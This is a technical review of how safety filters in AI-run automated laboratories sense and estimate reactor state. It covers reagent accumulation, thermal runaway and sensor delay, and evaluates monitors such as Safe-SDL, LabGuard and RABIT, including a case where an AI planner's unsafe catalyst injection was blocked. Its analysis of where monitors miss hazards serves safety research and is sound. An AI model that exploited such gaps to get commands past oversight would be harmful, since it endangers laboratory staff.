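# Process sensing and state estimation for laboratory safety filters

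## What does a safety filter need to know about a reaction?

A laboratory safety filter is software that checks each command a decision-maker sends to the instruments of an automated laboratory, and passes, changes or blocks it according to the condition of the experiment. The decision-maker is increasingly an AI system. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that couples experimental planning, automated execution and measurement feedback in a closed loop. Software chooses the next step, pumps and robots carry it out, and the measurements inform the next choice.

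The filter depends on process sensing, which measures what is happening in the equipment, and state estimation, which infers what no instrument measures. Both matter most where a wrong command can do lasting harm, and reactions that release heat are the standard case. *Performance of Runaway Detection in a Batch Reactor using Thermal Runaway Criteria* (Kouhili, Vernières-Hassimi and Estel, 2022) cites an analysis that traced 25% of accidents in the French chemical industry to thermal runaway, the self-accelerating heating that begins when a reaction releases heat faster than cooling removes it. The same heat balance applies to laboratory reactors, though they are smaller than industrial ones.

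### One command, from planner to pump

*AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robotic platform that repeatedly issues the command "add more reagent". Its AI planner adds sodium hydroxide to hydrochloric acid drop by drop and is instructed not to act while the pH is still changing. That instruction is a crude rule for when to act on a reading.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a longer procedure. The planner's command starts as a logged request with a target value. A safety kernel, the trusted software in the middle layer, reserves the pump and the reactor for exclusive use and records the current sensor readings. It then simulates the addition in a digital twin, a computer model kept in step with the laboratory through sensor data and command logs. It tests the whole simulated path against the limits, since a reaction can cross a limit on the way to an acceptable end point. The pump runs only after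 this test. The system aborts if the readings stray too far from the prediction, and finally checks that the result matches the target. Closer to the hardware, a control barrier function (a function of the state that is non-negative where operation is safe) adjusts commands near the safety boundary.

Other designs check less. In *PUDA* (2026), the AI agent picks a named command and fills in its parameters, validation software checks the structure, and reviewed driver code moves the hardware. The driver, the validator, interlocks or people have to handle device-specific limits. A well-formed request for 5 mL can therefore pass every structural check and still be wrong for the reaction at that moment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) states that it is still unclear how such safeguards should work together within one laboratory.

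In robotics, *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safety filter as a system that monitors an autonomous system while it runs and, where necessary, modifies the intended action to prevent a catastrophic failure. A filter on a pump can let a dose through, slow it or stop it. No command can remove the reagent once it is in the vessel, so the filter has to assess each dose before the pump adds it, using the information then available about the vessel's contents.

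### Command, reading, estimate and truth

Software often stores one number for a quantity that has four: a commanded value, a reading, an estimated state and a true state. Suppose a planner commands 50 mmol of reagent. The pump counts its own motor steps and returns a reading of 50 mmol. A state estimator, an algorithm that infers the process state from readings, past commands and a model, subtracts the amount that should have reacted by now and estimates that 5 mmol remains unreacted. But a bubble in the line let only 45 mmol into the vessel, and none of it has reacted because the catalyst is dead. The true state is therefore 45 mmol of unreacted reagent, and only the true state determines what the reaction will do next.

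Hsu and colleagues make the same distinction formally. The state is a set of variables sufficient to predict the system's behaviour. A measurement is a function of that state, the command and a disturbance, which includes noise and blocked views. When the controller can't observe the state directly, it uses an information state, which encodes the initial knowledge and every observation since, either as probabilities over possible states or as the set of states that remain possible. Zhang and colleagues apply this view to laboratories, treating temperatures and concentrations as partly observed, through measurements that may be late or noisy.

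Merging the four is sometimes defensible. *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (2026) explicitly assumes that commanded and physically realised settings are equal within tolerance, and reports an experimental check of that assumption. It uses "laboratory state" to mean the restorable configuration in software, not the full physical state. This is reasonable for a mirror, which stays at the angle where the motor left it, but harder to defend for a reaction, because the reagent keeps reacting after the pump stops.

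The perception module in *LabEvolver* (2026) turns feedback into structured variables. During pH adjustment, it updates a beaker's recorded mass and pH from the balance and the pH meter. Those two variables may be enough for a quick neutralisation. For a slow reaction that gives off heat, the filter also needs the amount of unreacted reagent, which neither instrument measures. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) enforces container volumes and chemical compatibility inside a digital twin before execution, so it checks commands against an estimated state that is only as accurate as the twin.

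### The heat balance

Consider a stirred vessel with a hollow outer wall, the jacket, through which coolant flows. In any short interval the reaction releases some heat. Part of it leaves through the wall, and the rest warms the contents:

heat stored = heat released by reaction − heat removed through the wall

C × dT/dt = Q − UA × (T − Tⱼ)

Here C is the heat capacity of the contents, the energy needed to warm them by one kelvin; T is their temperature and Tⱼ is the jacket's; and Q is the rate of heat release in watts. U is the heat flow through each square metre of wall per kelvin of temperature difference, and A is the wall's area, so UA is the total heat flow in watts per kelvin of difference. Kouhili and colleagues use this balance in a model of formic acid reacting with hydrogen peroxide, which their team validated by experiment. They plot its prediction against the measured temperature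 of a 1.2-litre batch.

Q equals the reaction rate r (moles per second) times the heat released per mole. The rate depends on temperature and on how much reagent is there to react, so a second balance has to run beside the first:

dn/dt = F − r

where n is the unreacted reagent and F the rate at which the pump adds it. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, define the state of such a reactor in just this way, as the amounts of each substance plus the temperature. A thermometer gives T. Nothing in an ordinary reactor gives n.

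One invented reactor will serve for the calculations from here on.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Heat capacity of the contents, C | 1 kJ/K |
| Heat transfer through the wall, UA | 5 W/K |
| Total dose of reagent | 0.5 mol |
| Heat released by the reaction | 100 kJ/mol |
| Dosing time | 3,000 s, at 10 mmol per minute |
| Operating temperature | 50 °C |
| Upper temperature limit | 70 °C |

These figures are ordinary. A heat capacity of 1 kJ/K corresponds to about 240 g of water or a little over half a kilogram of a typical organic liquid, based on the specific heats in *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a handbook from ESCIS, the Swiss chemical industry's expert commission for safety. The handbook lists reaction heats of 96 kJ/mol for epoxidation and 120 kJ/mol for amination. If the reagent reacts as soon as it enters, the reaction releases 50 kJ over 3,000 s, or 16.7 W. The wall transfers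 that much heat when the jacket is at 46.7 °C, 3.3 K below the contents.

### Same temperature, different danger

Reagent seldom reacts the moment it enters. What has gone in and not yet reacted is the accumulation, and it holds heat that the thermometer does not show. The adiabatic temperature rise is the warming that would follow if the mixture released all its remaining reaction heat with no cooling. For the whole dose, 0.5 mol at 100 kJ/mol makes 50 kJ, and 50 kJ in contents of 1 kJ/K makes 50 K. ESCIS scales this by the accumulated fraction, and Salim and Sharratt (2019), in *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, add the result to the operating temperature to find where a cooling failure would lead:

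highest temperature = operating temperature + accumulated fraction × total adiabatic rise

If the whole dose accumulated before reacting, its heat would take the example reactor from 50 °C to 100 °C. Each minute of dosing adds 10 mmol of reagent, which can release 1 kJ and warm the reactor by 1 K. The 70 °C limit allows a rise of 20 K, which corresponds to 0.2 mol of unreacted reagent, or twenty minutes of dosing with no reaction.

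Suppose the dose is run in two reactors that differ only in reaction speed. In each, a fixed fraction of the unreacted reagent reacts every second, so that a molecule lasts one minute on average in the fast reactor and 25 minutes in the slow one, and cooling holds both at 50 °C. When dosing ends, the fast reactor contains 0.01 mol of unreacted reagent and could reach 51 °C. The slow one contains 0.216 mol and could reach 71.6 °C, above the limit. Both thermometers still read 50 °C, and the heat release is similar, 16.7 W against 14.4 W, so the jacket temperatures differ by less than half a kelvin. A filter that uses only the present temperature cannot distinguish the reactors, because the difference lies in their history.

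A lower temperature reading does not mean the reaction is safer, either. Westerterp, in a study of semi-batch reactors (those that receive a reagent gradually), found that slight overcooling can let reactants build up and lead to overheating later. ESCIS's rule of thumb is that reaction rates double or triple with every 10 K increase. If the slow reaction runs at 40 °C and half the speed, the unreacted amount at the end of dosing rises to 0.316 mol, and the highest temperature is again 71.6 °C. If the rate falls to a third, the highest temperature is 76.5 °C.

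Whether the slow reactor counts as unsafe depends on which failures the filter has to allow for. If the coolant keeps flowing, the leftover reagent reacts harmlessly. Hsu and colleagues distinguish states that break a limit from states that do not yet break it but from which no action can prevent a violation, such as a drone still clear of an obstacle but flying at it too fast to stop. Once the coolant fails, the slow reactor is in the second kind of state. It warms at first by less than 1 K per minute, and if the rate doubles every 10 K, it passes 70 °C a little under half an hour later. By then the filter has no dosing command left to block. It would have had to slow the pump about 40 minutes into the 50-minute dose, when the accumulation passed 0.2 mol, even though the thermometer reading had stayed at 50 °C.

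Besides using up a margin, accumulation can cause a runaway, because a hotter reaction releases heat faster. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which reviewed 90 accidents, explains that heat removal grows linearly with temperature, while heat production grows exponentially. In the example, the wall removes 5 W more for every kelvin of warming. If the reaction rate doubles every 10 K, heat release grows by about 7% per kelvin. At the normal 16.7 W, that is only 1.2 W, so the reactor returns to its normal temperature after a disturbance. At about 72 W, the two increases are equal. Above that, with the jacket at a constant temperature, each kelvin of warming adds more heat than the wall can remove, and the reaction runs away until the reagent is used up. (If the rate triples every 10 K, the threshold is about 45 W.) Heat release stays well below these thresholds when reagent is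 dosed at the planned rate and reacts as fast as it is added, but it can exceed them when a stalled reaction suddenly starts. If 0.25 mol accumulated while the stirrer was stopped and then reacted at the fast reactor's rate, it would initially release more than 400 W.

ESCIS records an accident of this kind. In a sulfonation, operators fed a molten aromatic compound and oleum (a very strong form of sulfuric acid) into a vessel whose agitator someone had accidentally moved to its highest position, clear of the liquid. The light melt floated on the cold, heavy oleum. The temperature sensor sat in the lower half and showed that the liquid there was cold, so the control system opened the steam heating fully. As the level rose, the agitator reached the liquid and began to mix the layers, and the accumulated reactants reacted. At 170 to 200 °C a decomposition reaction also began, and the vessel's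 cover ruptured. The temperature reading was accurate throughout, and the error lay in inferring the state of the whole vessel from it.

### What the example leaves out

The balance omits the reagent's heat capacity, which Zhou and Matias include in theirs. The omission is tolerable for 50 g of an organic liquid entering at 20 °C, because the feed would absorb only about 0.9 W on average and add 9% to the heat capacity. A dilute aqueous feed would matter much more. The balance also omits stirring heat, which Kähm and Vassiliadis (2018), in *Thermal stability criterion integrated in model predictive control for batch reactors*, put at 10 W per cubic metre for a thin, watery mixture, or a few milliwatts at this scale. They warn that viscous mixtures are different. They also give the jacket its own energy balance, whereas the example treats Tⱼ as given.

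Two further simplifications matter more. The example keeps UA constant, but in one of ESCIS's cases, a 2.5 m³ vessel of sulfuric acid, halving the agitator speed cut the heat transfer coefficient from 590 to 420 W/m²K. The example also has only one reaction. In ESCIS's typical accident, the intended reaction overheats first and sets off a decomposition, which may release 2,000 kJ/kg, enough in theory to raise the temperature by 1,000 K. The example's 70 °C limit represents any such hazard at higher temperatures.

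### What sensors cover

Zhou and Matias list the signals that a plant normally has, which are reactor temperature, pressure where there is a gas phase, the flows of feed and coolant, and the controllers' own outputs. They note that composition generally isn't measured online. Laboratory reactors often add stirrer speed, and better-equipped ones add spectra, which can track some of the substances in the mixture. Each signal covers one part of the balance. Flow gives F, and the two temperatures help determine Q, from which a filter can work back towards n by heat-flow estimation. Stirrer speed gives only limited support to the assumption that the temperature is uniform, because an agitator can turn without mixing the contents, as it did in the sulfonation accident, when it was turning in air.

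Accumulation is the main quantity that usually has no sensor. Local hot spots come next, because a thermometer measures the temperature only at its own location. At Himeji, Japan, in 2012, acrylic acid stood too long at too high a temperature in the upper part of a storage tank. According to the European Commission, the tank had too few thermometers for anyone to detect the problem before polymerisation was under way. The tank exploded, killing one firefighter and injuring 36 other people.

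Unexpected intermediates and side reactions are harder still, because a filter can only estimate what its model contains. Salim and Sharratt recount that at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, operators shut off the steam and the stirrer before a batch was finished. Heat left in the jacket warmed the top layer of liquid near the wall to about 180 °C, which started a slow decomposition that nobody knew about. The known decomposition started at about 280 °C, so even with a thermometer in that layer, a filter based on the chemistry known then would have calculated a safety margin of about 100 K.

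## What do today's laboratory filters assume about their sensors?

A filter for the example reactor would need the temperature, the amount of unreacted reagent, and an estimate of the possible error in each. Published laboratory filters usually have a temperature, but they seldom estimate unreacted reagent and almost never attach an error to either figure. They also differ in where their values come from, and few developers have tested what happens when a reading is bad.

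### Pausing a pump on a temperature reading

The Chemputer, a programmable synthesis robot from the University of Glasgow, used to run without feedback, carrying out a written procedure regardless of what happened in the flask. Leonov, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine*, gave it seven sensors. Six are inexpensive and measure colour, internal temperature, pH, conductivity, the presence of liquid in the tubing, and room conditions (temperature, pressure and humidity). The seventh appears to be a camera pointed at the hardware.

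The team tested temperature feedback on the oxidation of a thioether (a sulfur compound) with hydrogen peroxide, a strongly exothermic reaction that they scaled up tenfold and ran with 25 g. The published procedure required the mixture to stay below 75 °C while the peroxide was added. The team's program checks the internal temperature probe during the addition and pauses whenever the reading rises above a threshold. The robot completed the addition without the mixture exceeding the limit.

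The procedure then called for heating the mixture to 85 °C, and during that step the probe, which was now only recording, registered an uncontrolled exotherm. The article gives no cause. Peroxide that had accumulated during the addition could have caused it, or a different reaction that starts only at higher temperatures. The pause rule could not have warned of either, because it compares one temperature with one threshold. Such a rule works when reagent reacts almost as soon as it enters. In the slow version of the example reactor, a rule that stopped the pump at 60 °C would never trigger.

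The platform relies on the camera and the liquid sensor to detect hardware failures. The most common critical failure was a broken syringe. Image-comparison software alerts the operator when the equipment looks different from normal. The liquid sensor returns 1 for a full tube and 0 for an empty one, so it can show that a transfer has failed but doesn't directly measure the volume delivered.

Leonov and colleagues did encounter one misleading sensor, in a nitrile synthesis. The mixture loses its colour as the iodine reacts, and the program was meant to stop at a fixed colour value. Changes in the room's lighting made fixed values unreliable, so the team used the rate of colour change instead. A constant offset doesn't affect the rate, but a lamp switched on halfway through would still register as a change. The team found the problem in ordinary use, and the article reports no comparable trial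 of the temperature probe, on which the safety rule depends.

### A forecast in place of a measurement

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, adds a predictive model. Its safety condition is h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, material inventories and progress through the procedure. For a reactor, h is the temperature limit minus the temperature, and a second condition restricts how fast the temperature may rise near the limit. Checking this second condition requires the rate of heat release, which the formula treats as a known function of x, so for the example reactor x would have to include the unmeasured accumulation. The formula does not distinguish the true state from a sensor reading of it, and *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that its guarantees "assume continuous state observation and control".

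The text surrounding Safe-SDL's safety condition warns that a failed sensor can corrupt the software's picture of the laboratory, and it recommends agreement between independent sensors before a safety-critical step. It also treats a persistent gap between forecast and observation as a sign of a poor model or a degrading sensor. These recommendations are sensible, but the paper doesn't quantify them, and none of them changes the safety condition. A later design, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, draws on Safe-SDL for the limits in its own digital twin, so it makes the same assumption.

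The paper's main chemical case concerns a thermal runaway. An AI planner orders a single injection of catalyst to finish a reaction quickly. The digital twin forecasts a temperature spike to 300 °C, and the safety kernel calculates that the forecast leaves the safe region. The system rejects the command and advises adding the catalyst more slowly. The planner then proposes dropwise addition over 30 minutes. The new forecast stays within bounds, so the system executes the command.

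The 300 °C is simulated, and because the filter blocked the command, the case can't show whether the forecast was right. *Safe-SDL* calls the intervention "documented" and links it to UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories, but doesn't specify the reaction, quantities, site or date, or give any measured temperatures. It defines useful performance measures, such as the false alarm rate and the delay before intervention, but reports no values for them. A closing note leaves "empirical deployment results" to future versions. The case is best read as an illustration of how the design should work.

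Adding a reagent slowly limits accumulation, because the reaction can't release more heat than the delivered reagent can supply. This limit doesn't apply to a catalyst, which the reaction doesn't use up. If the reactants are already in the vessel, as the planner's wish for rapid completion suggests, all their potential heat (the full 50 K in the example reactor) is there before any catalyst is added. Dropwise addition still lowers the peak rate of heat release, so the second forecast may well be correct while the coolant flows. But if cooling failed early in the addition, stopping the pump would not stop the reaction.

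A forecast also depends on its starting point. Suppose that 40 minutes into the dose, a planner requests injection of the remaining 0.1 mol of reagent at once. A twin modelling the fast reaction starts from 0.01 mol of unreacted reagent and forecasts at most 61 °C, even without cooling, so the command passes. If the reaction is actually the slow one, 0.2 mol is still unreacted and the temperature peaks at 80 °C, 10 K above the limit. The sensor readings that Safe-SDL records before it simulates would not reveal the mistake.

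### The right mass and the wrong molecule

*Safe-SDL* also describes an incident in which the instrument worked correctly. An AI-directed synthesis made the intended product and an unexpected cyclic by-product. The two were isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A mass spectrometer sorts ions by their mass-to-charge ratio, which was identical for both, so the standard analysis initially failed to distinguish them. The system treated the synthesis as successful, continued with the next steps and produced a complex mixture.

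The incident caused scientific damage but injured nobody. Safe-SDL cites two publications for it, including the perspective article *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), but does not identify the laboratory or the compounds. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which responds to how the atoms are connected. A more precise mass reading would not have helped, because isomers have exactly the same mass. A filter that used the same record would have checked every later command, including additions of reactive chemicals, against the wrong contents.

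### Turning written rules into monitors

Laboratories keep much of their safety knowledge in prose, such as manuals, hazard statements and standard procedures. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, convert these texts into checks that a robot's controller can run. Take a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. A language model reads the rule and fills in six fields:

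- the type of constraint (chemical incompatibility)
- the substances
- the condition to test (whether the destination already holds an incompatible substance)
- the actions concerned (pour, transfer, mix)
- the severity
- the response (block)

A compiler rejects malformed entries and unknown substances. For each remaining entry, it picks a ready-made check function for the type of constraint and fills in the substances or thresholds. The system doesn't use a language model while the robot is running. When the controller proposes a pour, the relevant monitors look up the contents of the destination container and allow, change or block the pour.

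LabGuard's headline result compares robots with different monitors, not a monitored robot with an unmonitored one. Unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes when an untuned language model wrote the monitors, and in 23.8% when the full LabGuard system wrote them using a fine-tuned model and rule-based recognition of substance names. Simple pattern matching gave 34.2%. In each trial, the rules came from a kind of document held out of training, so the result measures how well the system translates unfamiliar rules. The safety layer logged the unsafe events, so a hazard that no monitor covers would probably have gone uncounted.

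Two smaller tests compare LabGuard with having no safety layer. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised task success from 10% to 40%. The team also replayed 70 scripted unsafe scenarios. The version without a safety layer caught 7, and the full system caught 41. Monitors compiled from correct human labels caught 54, which were all the scenarios the existing monitor types could express. No version caught the other 16. The paper gives tracking exothermic reactions as an example of a missing monitor type, so LabGuard could not check for the example reactor's main hazard even if it translated every rule correctly.

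All the monitors read their state from LabUtopia, a laboratory simulator that supplies the substance, volume, temperature and capacity of each container and the position of the robot, with no sensor error. On a real bench, the temperature would be a sensor reading, and the volume might be only a running total of past commands. LabGuard computes a risk score that includes an uncertainty term weighted at 20%, but the score is mainly diagnostic. Yang and colleagues state that physical use would need further validation with sensing noise and calibration errors.

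### Rules on a real bench

*LabEvolver*, from July 2026, runs its checks on a physical robot arm that pours liquids and adjusts solutions. Each proposed action must pass three checks. The interface check tests whether the command is well formed. The procedural check tests whether the action fits the progress of the experiment, and blocks, for example, picking up the pH meter while the gripper still holds a test tube. The physical check tests whether the action and any measurement it involves are feasible in the current state, which comes from a depth camera, a balance and a water-quality meter. If any check fails, the robot does not move and the planner receives an explanation.

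In trials that used three different language models to adjust a solution to pH 5, the gate blocked an average of 6 actions per run when the planner had no memory of past experiments and 0.67 when it did. One model proposed 15 of the 18 actions blocked without memory. The drop shows that the planner learned to propose fewer invalid actions, but it is little evidence of how well the gate works, because the count leaves out any bad actions the gate let through.

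Using a balance improves on trusting the pump. In *LabEvolver*'s pouring tests, 41 of 43 pours came within 0.2 g of the target. The bubble in the earlier example kept 5 mmol of reagent out of the vessel, which is 0.5 g at about 100 g/mol, and a balance used in this way would detect that. The pH results are harder to judge because the same meter seems to have been used both to guide the robot and to check whether it had succeeded. If the meter read 0.5 units low, the robot would stop at a true pH of 5.5 and the trial would still count as a success. A robustness analysis of the perception module is in a supplement, and the main experiments include no miscalibrated instrument.

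An older system, by contrast, works largely without sensors. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) describe it in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, and developed it with the Hein Lab, a robotic chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. It has eleven general rules, such as a ban on moving an arm into a device whose door is closed, and four specific to that laboratory. The software intercepts each command, tests its preconditions and predicts the resulting state. After execution, it queries the devices for their actual state and stops the experiment if this differs from the prediction. The comparison covers only what the devices can report. For a hotplate, the rule limits the temperature requested in the command, which may differ from the temperature of the liquid.

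To test RABIT, a collaborator acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 unsafe changes to scripts for a test bench of low-cost arms and mock devices. RABIT detected 8 at first, 12 after modification and 13 (81%) with a simulator added, and it raised no false alarms. The paper warns against reading the 81% as a detection rate for everyday use. In one of the missed cases, the arm failed to pick up a vial and the experiment continued because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it.

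That failure and the absence of false alarms are related, because a rule that reads only commands can't react to a noisy reading or detect a missing vial. Staff at the neighbouring Berlinguette Lab told Wattoo and colleagues that they had once used safety sensors but had given them up because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms. Giving up sensors is understandable for collisions, which depend mostly on the position of a door or an arm, but it would not suit a reaction that can accumulate reagent.

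| System | What the filter reads | Source of the values | Uncertainty in the check | Test with bad readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonov and colleagues | Internal temperature, colour, liquid in tubing | Physical sensors | None described | Unplanned: changing room light |
| *Safe-SDL* | Full laboratory state | Sensors and digital twin | Only in forecasts | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Container contents and temperature, robot position | Simulator | One term in a risk score | None; left to later work |
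| *LabEvolver* | Objects, mass, pH, conductivity | Camera, balance, meter | None described | None in the main experiments |
| Wattoo and colleagues | Doors, gripper, containers, device settings | Commands and device status | None | None; 16 program bugs |

These evaluations provide reasonable evidence that rule-checking software can catch unsafe commands that a planner or programmer would otherwise send, provided that someone has written the right rule and the recorded state is correct. The systems missed hazards that no rule covered or that depended on facts no sensor measured. No system in the table was deliberately tested with a sensor that returned a plausible but wrong value.

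### Planted faults, and which ones are missing

Some newer projects do plant faults, but mostly in the robot's actions. *LabRobFail* (2026) automatically generates robot failures in a simulated chemistry laboratory and tests whether AI models can detect, locate and classify them. In *AEGIS* (2026), Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues planted failures on a real OT-2, a low-cost liquid-handling robot that ships with no way to sense whether it has drawn up or dispensed liquid. Software compares camera images of the pipette during each transfer with images of normal transfers, and passes doubtful cases to a vision-language model.

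The camera system caught a missing pipette tip in all five trials. In the standard setting, it caught partial dispensing in three of five trials each for red and yellow dye, and in none of five for water. When the vision-language model judged every transfer, the system caught all five for each dye but only one of five for water. Setty and colleagues thus measured the limits of a working camera, which mostly misses the under-delivery that a bubble causes when the reagent is colourless. The model also reported low confidence when it judged water, which gives a filter some warning not to rely on the verdict.

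The closest thing to a sensor-fault test is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which simulates a chemical plant where AI agents respond to faults. The simulated faults can include a biased pressure sensor. The study ran 20 fault scenarios with four language models and five ways of validating the agents' actions, including no validation, an AI judge, a digital twin and fixed rule checks. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With agents using the smallest language model, it stopped 13 times without validation, 7 times with fixed rule checks and 15 times with the AI judge.

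These figures support fixed rules over an AI judge, at least for a weak model, but they don't isolate the effect of a bad reading, because the totals combine all 20 scenarios. The digital twin also matched the simulated plant exactly, which no twin of a real reactor can do. The plant's reaction absorbs heat, so the kind of runaway described for the example reactor can't occur.

The gap matters because laboratory instruments change in use. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review, warns that instrument drift can quickly degrade control policies that assume stable conditions. Newer designs have begun to address such problems. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) includes calibration status in the laboratory state that its checks use. Zhang and colleagues require a safe shutdown after complete sensor failure and list fault injection among the tests still to do.

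A simple version of the missing test would need no new hardware, because a simulator such as LabGuard's already passes a temperature to the monitors. Researchers could shift that value by a few kelvin, freeze it or delay it while leaving the simulated liquid unchanged. They could then count how many unsafe commands the filter allows and how many safe ones it blocks.

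## How far behind the reaction are the readings?

Every reading describes the reactor as it was some time earlier, because of lag and dead time. Lag is a sensor's gradual response to a changing quantity, and dead time is a fixed interval after a change before any reading can show it. These delays matter little while the reactor is steady, but they become important when it is heating up, which is when the filter has to act.

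### How a probe lags

A thermometer measures its own temperature, and heat needs time to travel from the liquid to the sensing element. The simplest description treats the probe as a single body that warms in proportion to its difference from the liquid:

τ × dTₘ/dt = T − Tₘ

Here T is the temperature of the liquid, Tₘ is the reading and τ is the time constant in seconds. If the liquid jumps to a new temperature and stays there, the reading has covered 63% of the change after one time constant, 90% after 2.3 and 95% after three. With τ = 20 s, when the liquid jumps from 50 °C to 60 °C, the sensor reads 56.3 °C after 20 s and 59 °C after 46 s.

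During a steady rise, the reading eventually climbs as fast as the liquid's temperature but stays below it by a constant gap, which the equation gives as τ times the rate of rise. At 0.5 K/s and τ = 20 s the gap is 10 K, so the example reactor would reach its 70 °C limit while the display showed 60 °C.

A runaway accelerates, which makes the error worse. Suppose the excess over the normal temperature grows exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 every g seconds. The excess in the reading then settles to a fixed fraction of the true one:

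fraction shown = 1 / (1 + τ/g)

When τ and g are both 20 s, the probe shows half the true excess. A true excess of 20 K reads as 10 K, and by the time the reading reaches 20 K, 14 s later, the true excess is 40 K. A margin of 10 K would cover the steady rise, but no constant margin covers exponential growth, because the error grows with the excess.

### Measured response times

The time constant depends on the layers between the liquid and the sensing element. A thermocouple, a junction of two metals whose voltage varies with temperature, can be a bare wire or sit inside a metal sheath. A resistance thermometer (RTD) usually has a sheathed platinum element whose resistance varies with temperature. Either can go into a thermowell, a closed metal pocket that protects the probe and lets staff remove it without opening the vessel. In *Characteristics variation of thermal time constant of thermocouples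 by the structure changes*, Gam (2009) measured time constants from 0.03 to 8.2 s in twelve thermocouples and found that they rose with sheath diameter. A chart from the manufacturer Omega, *Comparison of Time Constant vs. Overall Outside Diameter of Bare Thermocouple Wires*, gives a few milliseconds for the finest bare wire.

A thermometer's response time can depend as much on its surroundings as on the probe. In *Bilateral comparison for determining the dynamic characteristic values of contact thermometers*, Augustin, Fröhlich and colleagues (2018) report tests of the same 3 mm sheathed thermocouple in two laboratories. It took less than 1 s to register 63% of a step change in temperature in flowing water, but about 20 s in moving air. Few manufacturers, they note, state the medium and flow used to measure response time, so a data sheet's "1 s" may not apply to the gas above a reaction.

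Flow speed has little effect on the response time of a thicker probe in water. Song, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *In Situ Response Time Measurement of RTD Based on LCSR Method*, tripled the water speed around a 6.4 mm resistance thermometer and shortened its response time by only 6%. Most of the delay was evidently inside the probe, where faster stirring can't reduce it. Thermowells are slower still, according to tests at a coal-fired power station reported in Power Magazine.

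| Sensor | Conditions | Time to 63% of a step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wire, 0.025 mm | Air at 20 m/s, calculated | 0.003 s | Omega |
| Sheathed thermocouple, 3 mm | Water at 0.4 m/s | 0.6 and 0.9 s (two laboratories) | Augustin and colleagues |
| Same | Air at 3 m/s | 22 and 19 s | Augustin and colleagues |
| Sheathed RTD, 6.4 mm | Water at 0.2 m/s | 6.5 s | Song and colleagues |
| Same | Water at 0.6 m/s | 6.1 s | Song and colleagues |
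| Old thermowell | Power plant, including the valve | About 70 s | Power Magazine |
| New thermowell | Same plant at full load, including the valve | 16 s, after 3.8 s of dead time | Power Magazine |

According to Song and colleagues, nuclear standards allow up to 3 s for a resistance thermometer without a casing and up to 20 s with one. The 20 s in the worked cases is therefore slow but realistic.

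Installation also affects response time. Research reported in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) found that the response time of one thermometer in one thermowell can change by as much as 50%, depending on how well it is seated. The usual laboratory test, plunging the probe into warm liquid, does not measure this effect. In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review of Resistance Temperature Detector Time Response Characteristics* put the errors of plunge tests for plant sensors at up to a factor of three. It favoured heating the installed sensor with a small current and recording how its temperature changes, which was accurate to about 10%. The heat starts inside the probe, so the result needs a mathematical conversion. In Song and colleagues' tests, the measured response time was about 83% too short before conversion and within 3.5% of the plunge-test result afterwards.

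A single time constant only approximates a probe's response. SAB Cable's *Response time mineral insulated thermocouples and resistance thermometers* notes that many probes don't follow the exponential curve, and lists the times to 50% and 90% instead. For a true first-order sensor, the time to 90% is 3.3 times the time to 50%. Augustin and colleagues' figures for the 3 mm thermocouple give ratios of 3.1 and 3.3 in the slowest air, but 2.5 and 2.7 in the slowest water. A ratio below 3.3 is consistent with a short delay before the reading starts to change, which a filter can treat as extra dead time.

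### Dead time

Composition readings usually have much longer dead times than temperature readings because the sample has to travel to the instrument. In *Operando Benchtop NMR Quantifies Carbonation, Water Crossover, and Liquid Products*, a pump circulates liquid from an electrochemical cell through an NMR spectrometer. The tubing and probe hold 5.8 mL and the flow is 2.5 mL per minute, so the spectra lag the cell by 2.3 minutes. The example reactor's pump adds 23 mmol of reagent in that time. If the reaction had stalled, the spectrum would not yet show this unreacted reagent, which is enough to cause 2.3 K of warming when it reacts.

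Acquiring the spectra adds to the delay. *Investigation of the cooperative-effects of Lewis- and Brønstedt acids* describes a jacketed reactor with an NMR spectrometer that records one spectrum a minute, each with 15 s of acquisition. After every ten spectra, the spectrometer readjusts its magnetic field before continuing. Each result also gets older until the next one arrives, so with the 2.3-minute loop and one spectrum a minute, the newest result would be about three and a half minutes old just before it was replaced.

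Readings from instruments on the same flask can therefore correspond to different moments. In *A process analyzer assembly*, a near-infrared probe sits directly in the mixture, a pump carries liquid to a Raman cell, and an autosampler injects a portion into an NMR spectrometer every five minutes. A filter that combined the latest value from each would be using a composition the mixture never had. Special equipment can make transport much faster. *A Stopped‐Flow Instrument for Millisecond Timescale Reaction Monitoring* reports a total dead time of 150 ms for mixing, transport and stopping the flow, but that instrument mixes small portions of reagent next to the detector rather than monitoring a vessel.

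Software causes dead time too. If a program polls a thermometer every 5 s, a change can go unread for almost 5 s, and network queues add more delay. These delays also vary, so the filter needs the worst-case delay as well as the average.

### From warming to action

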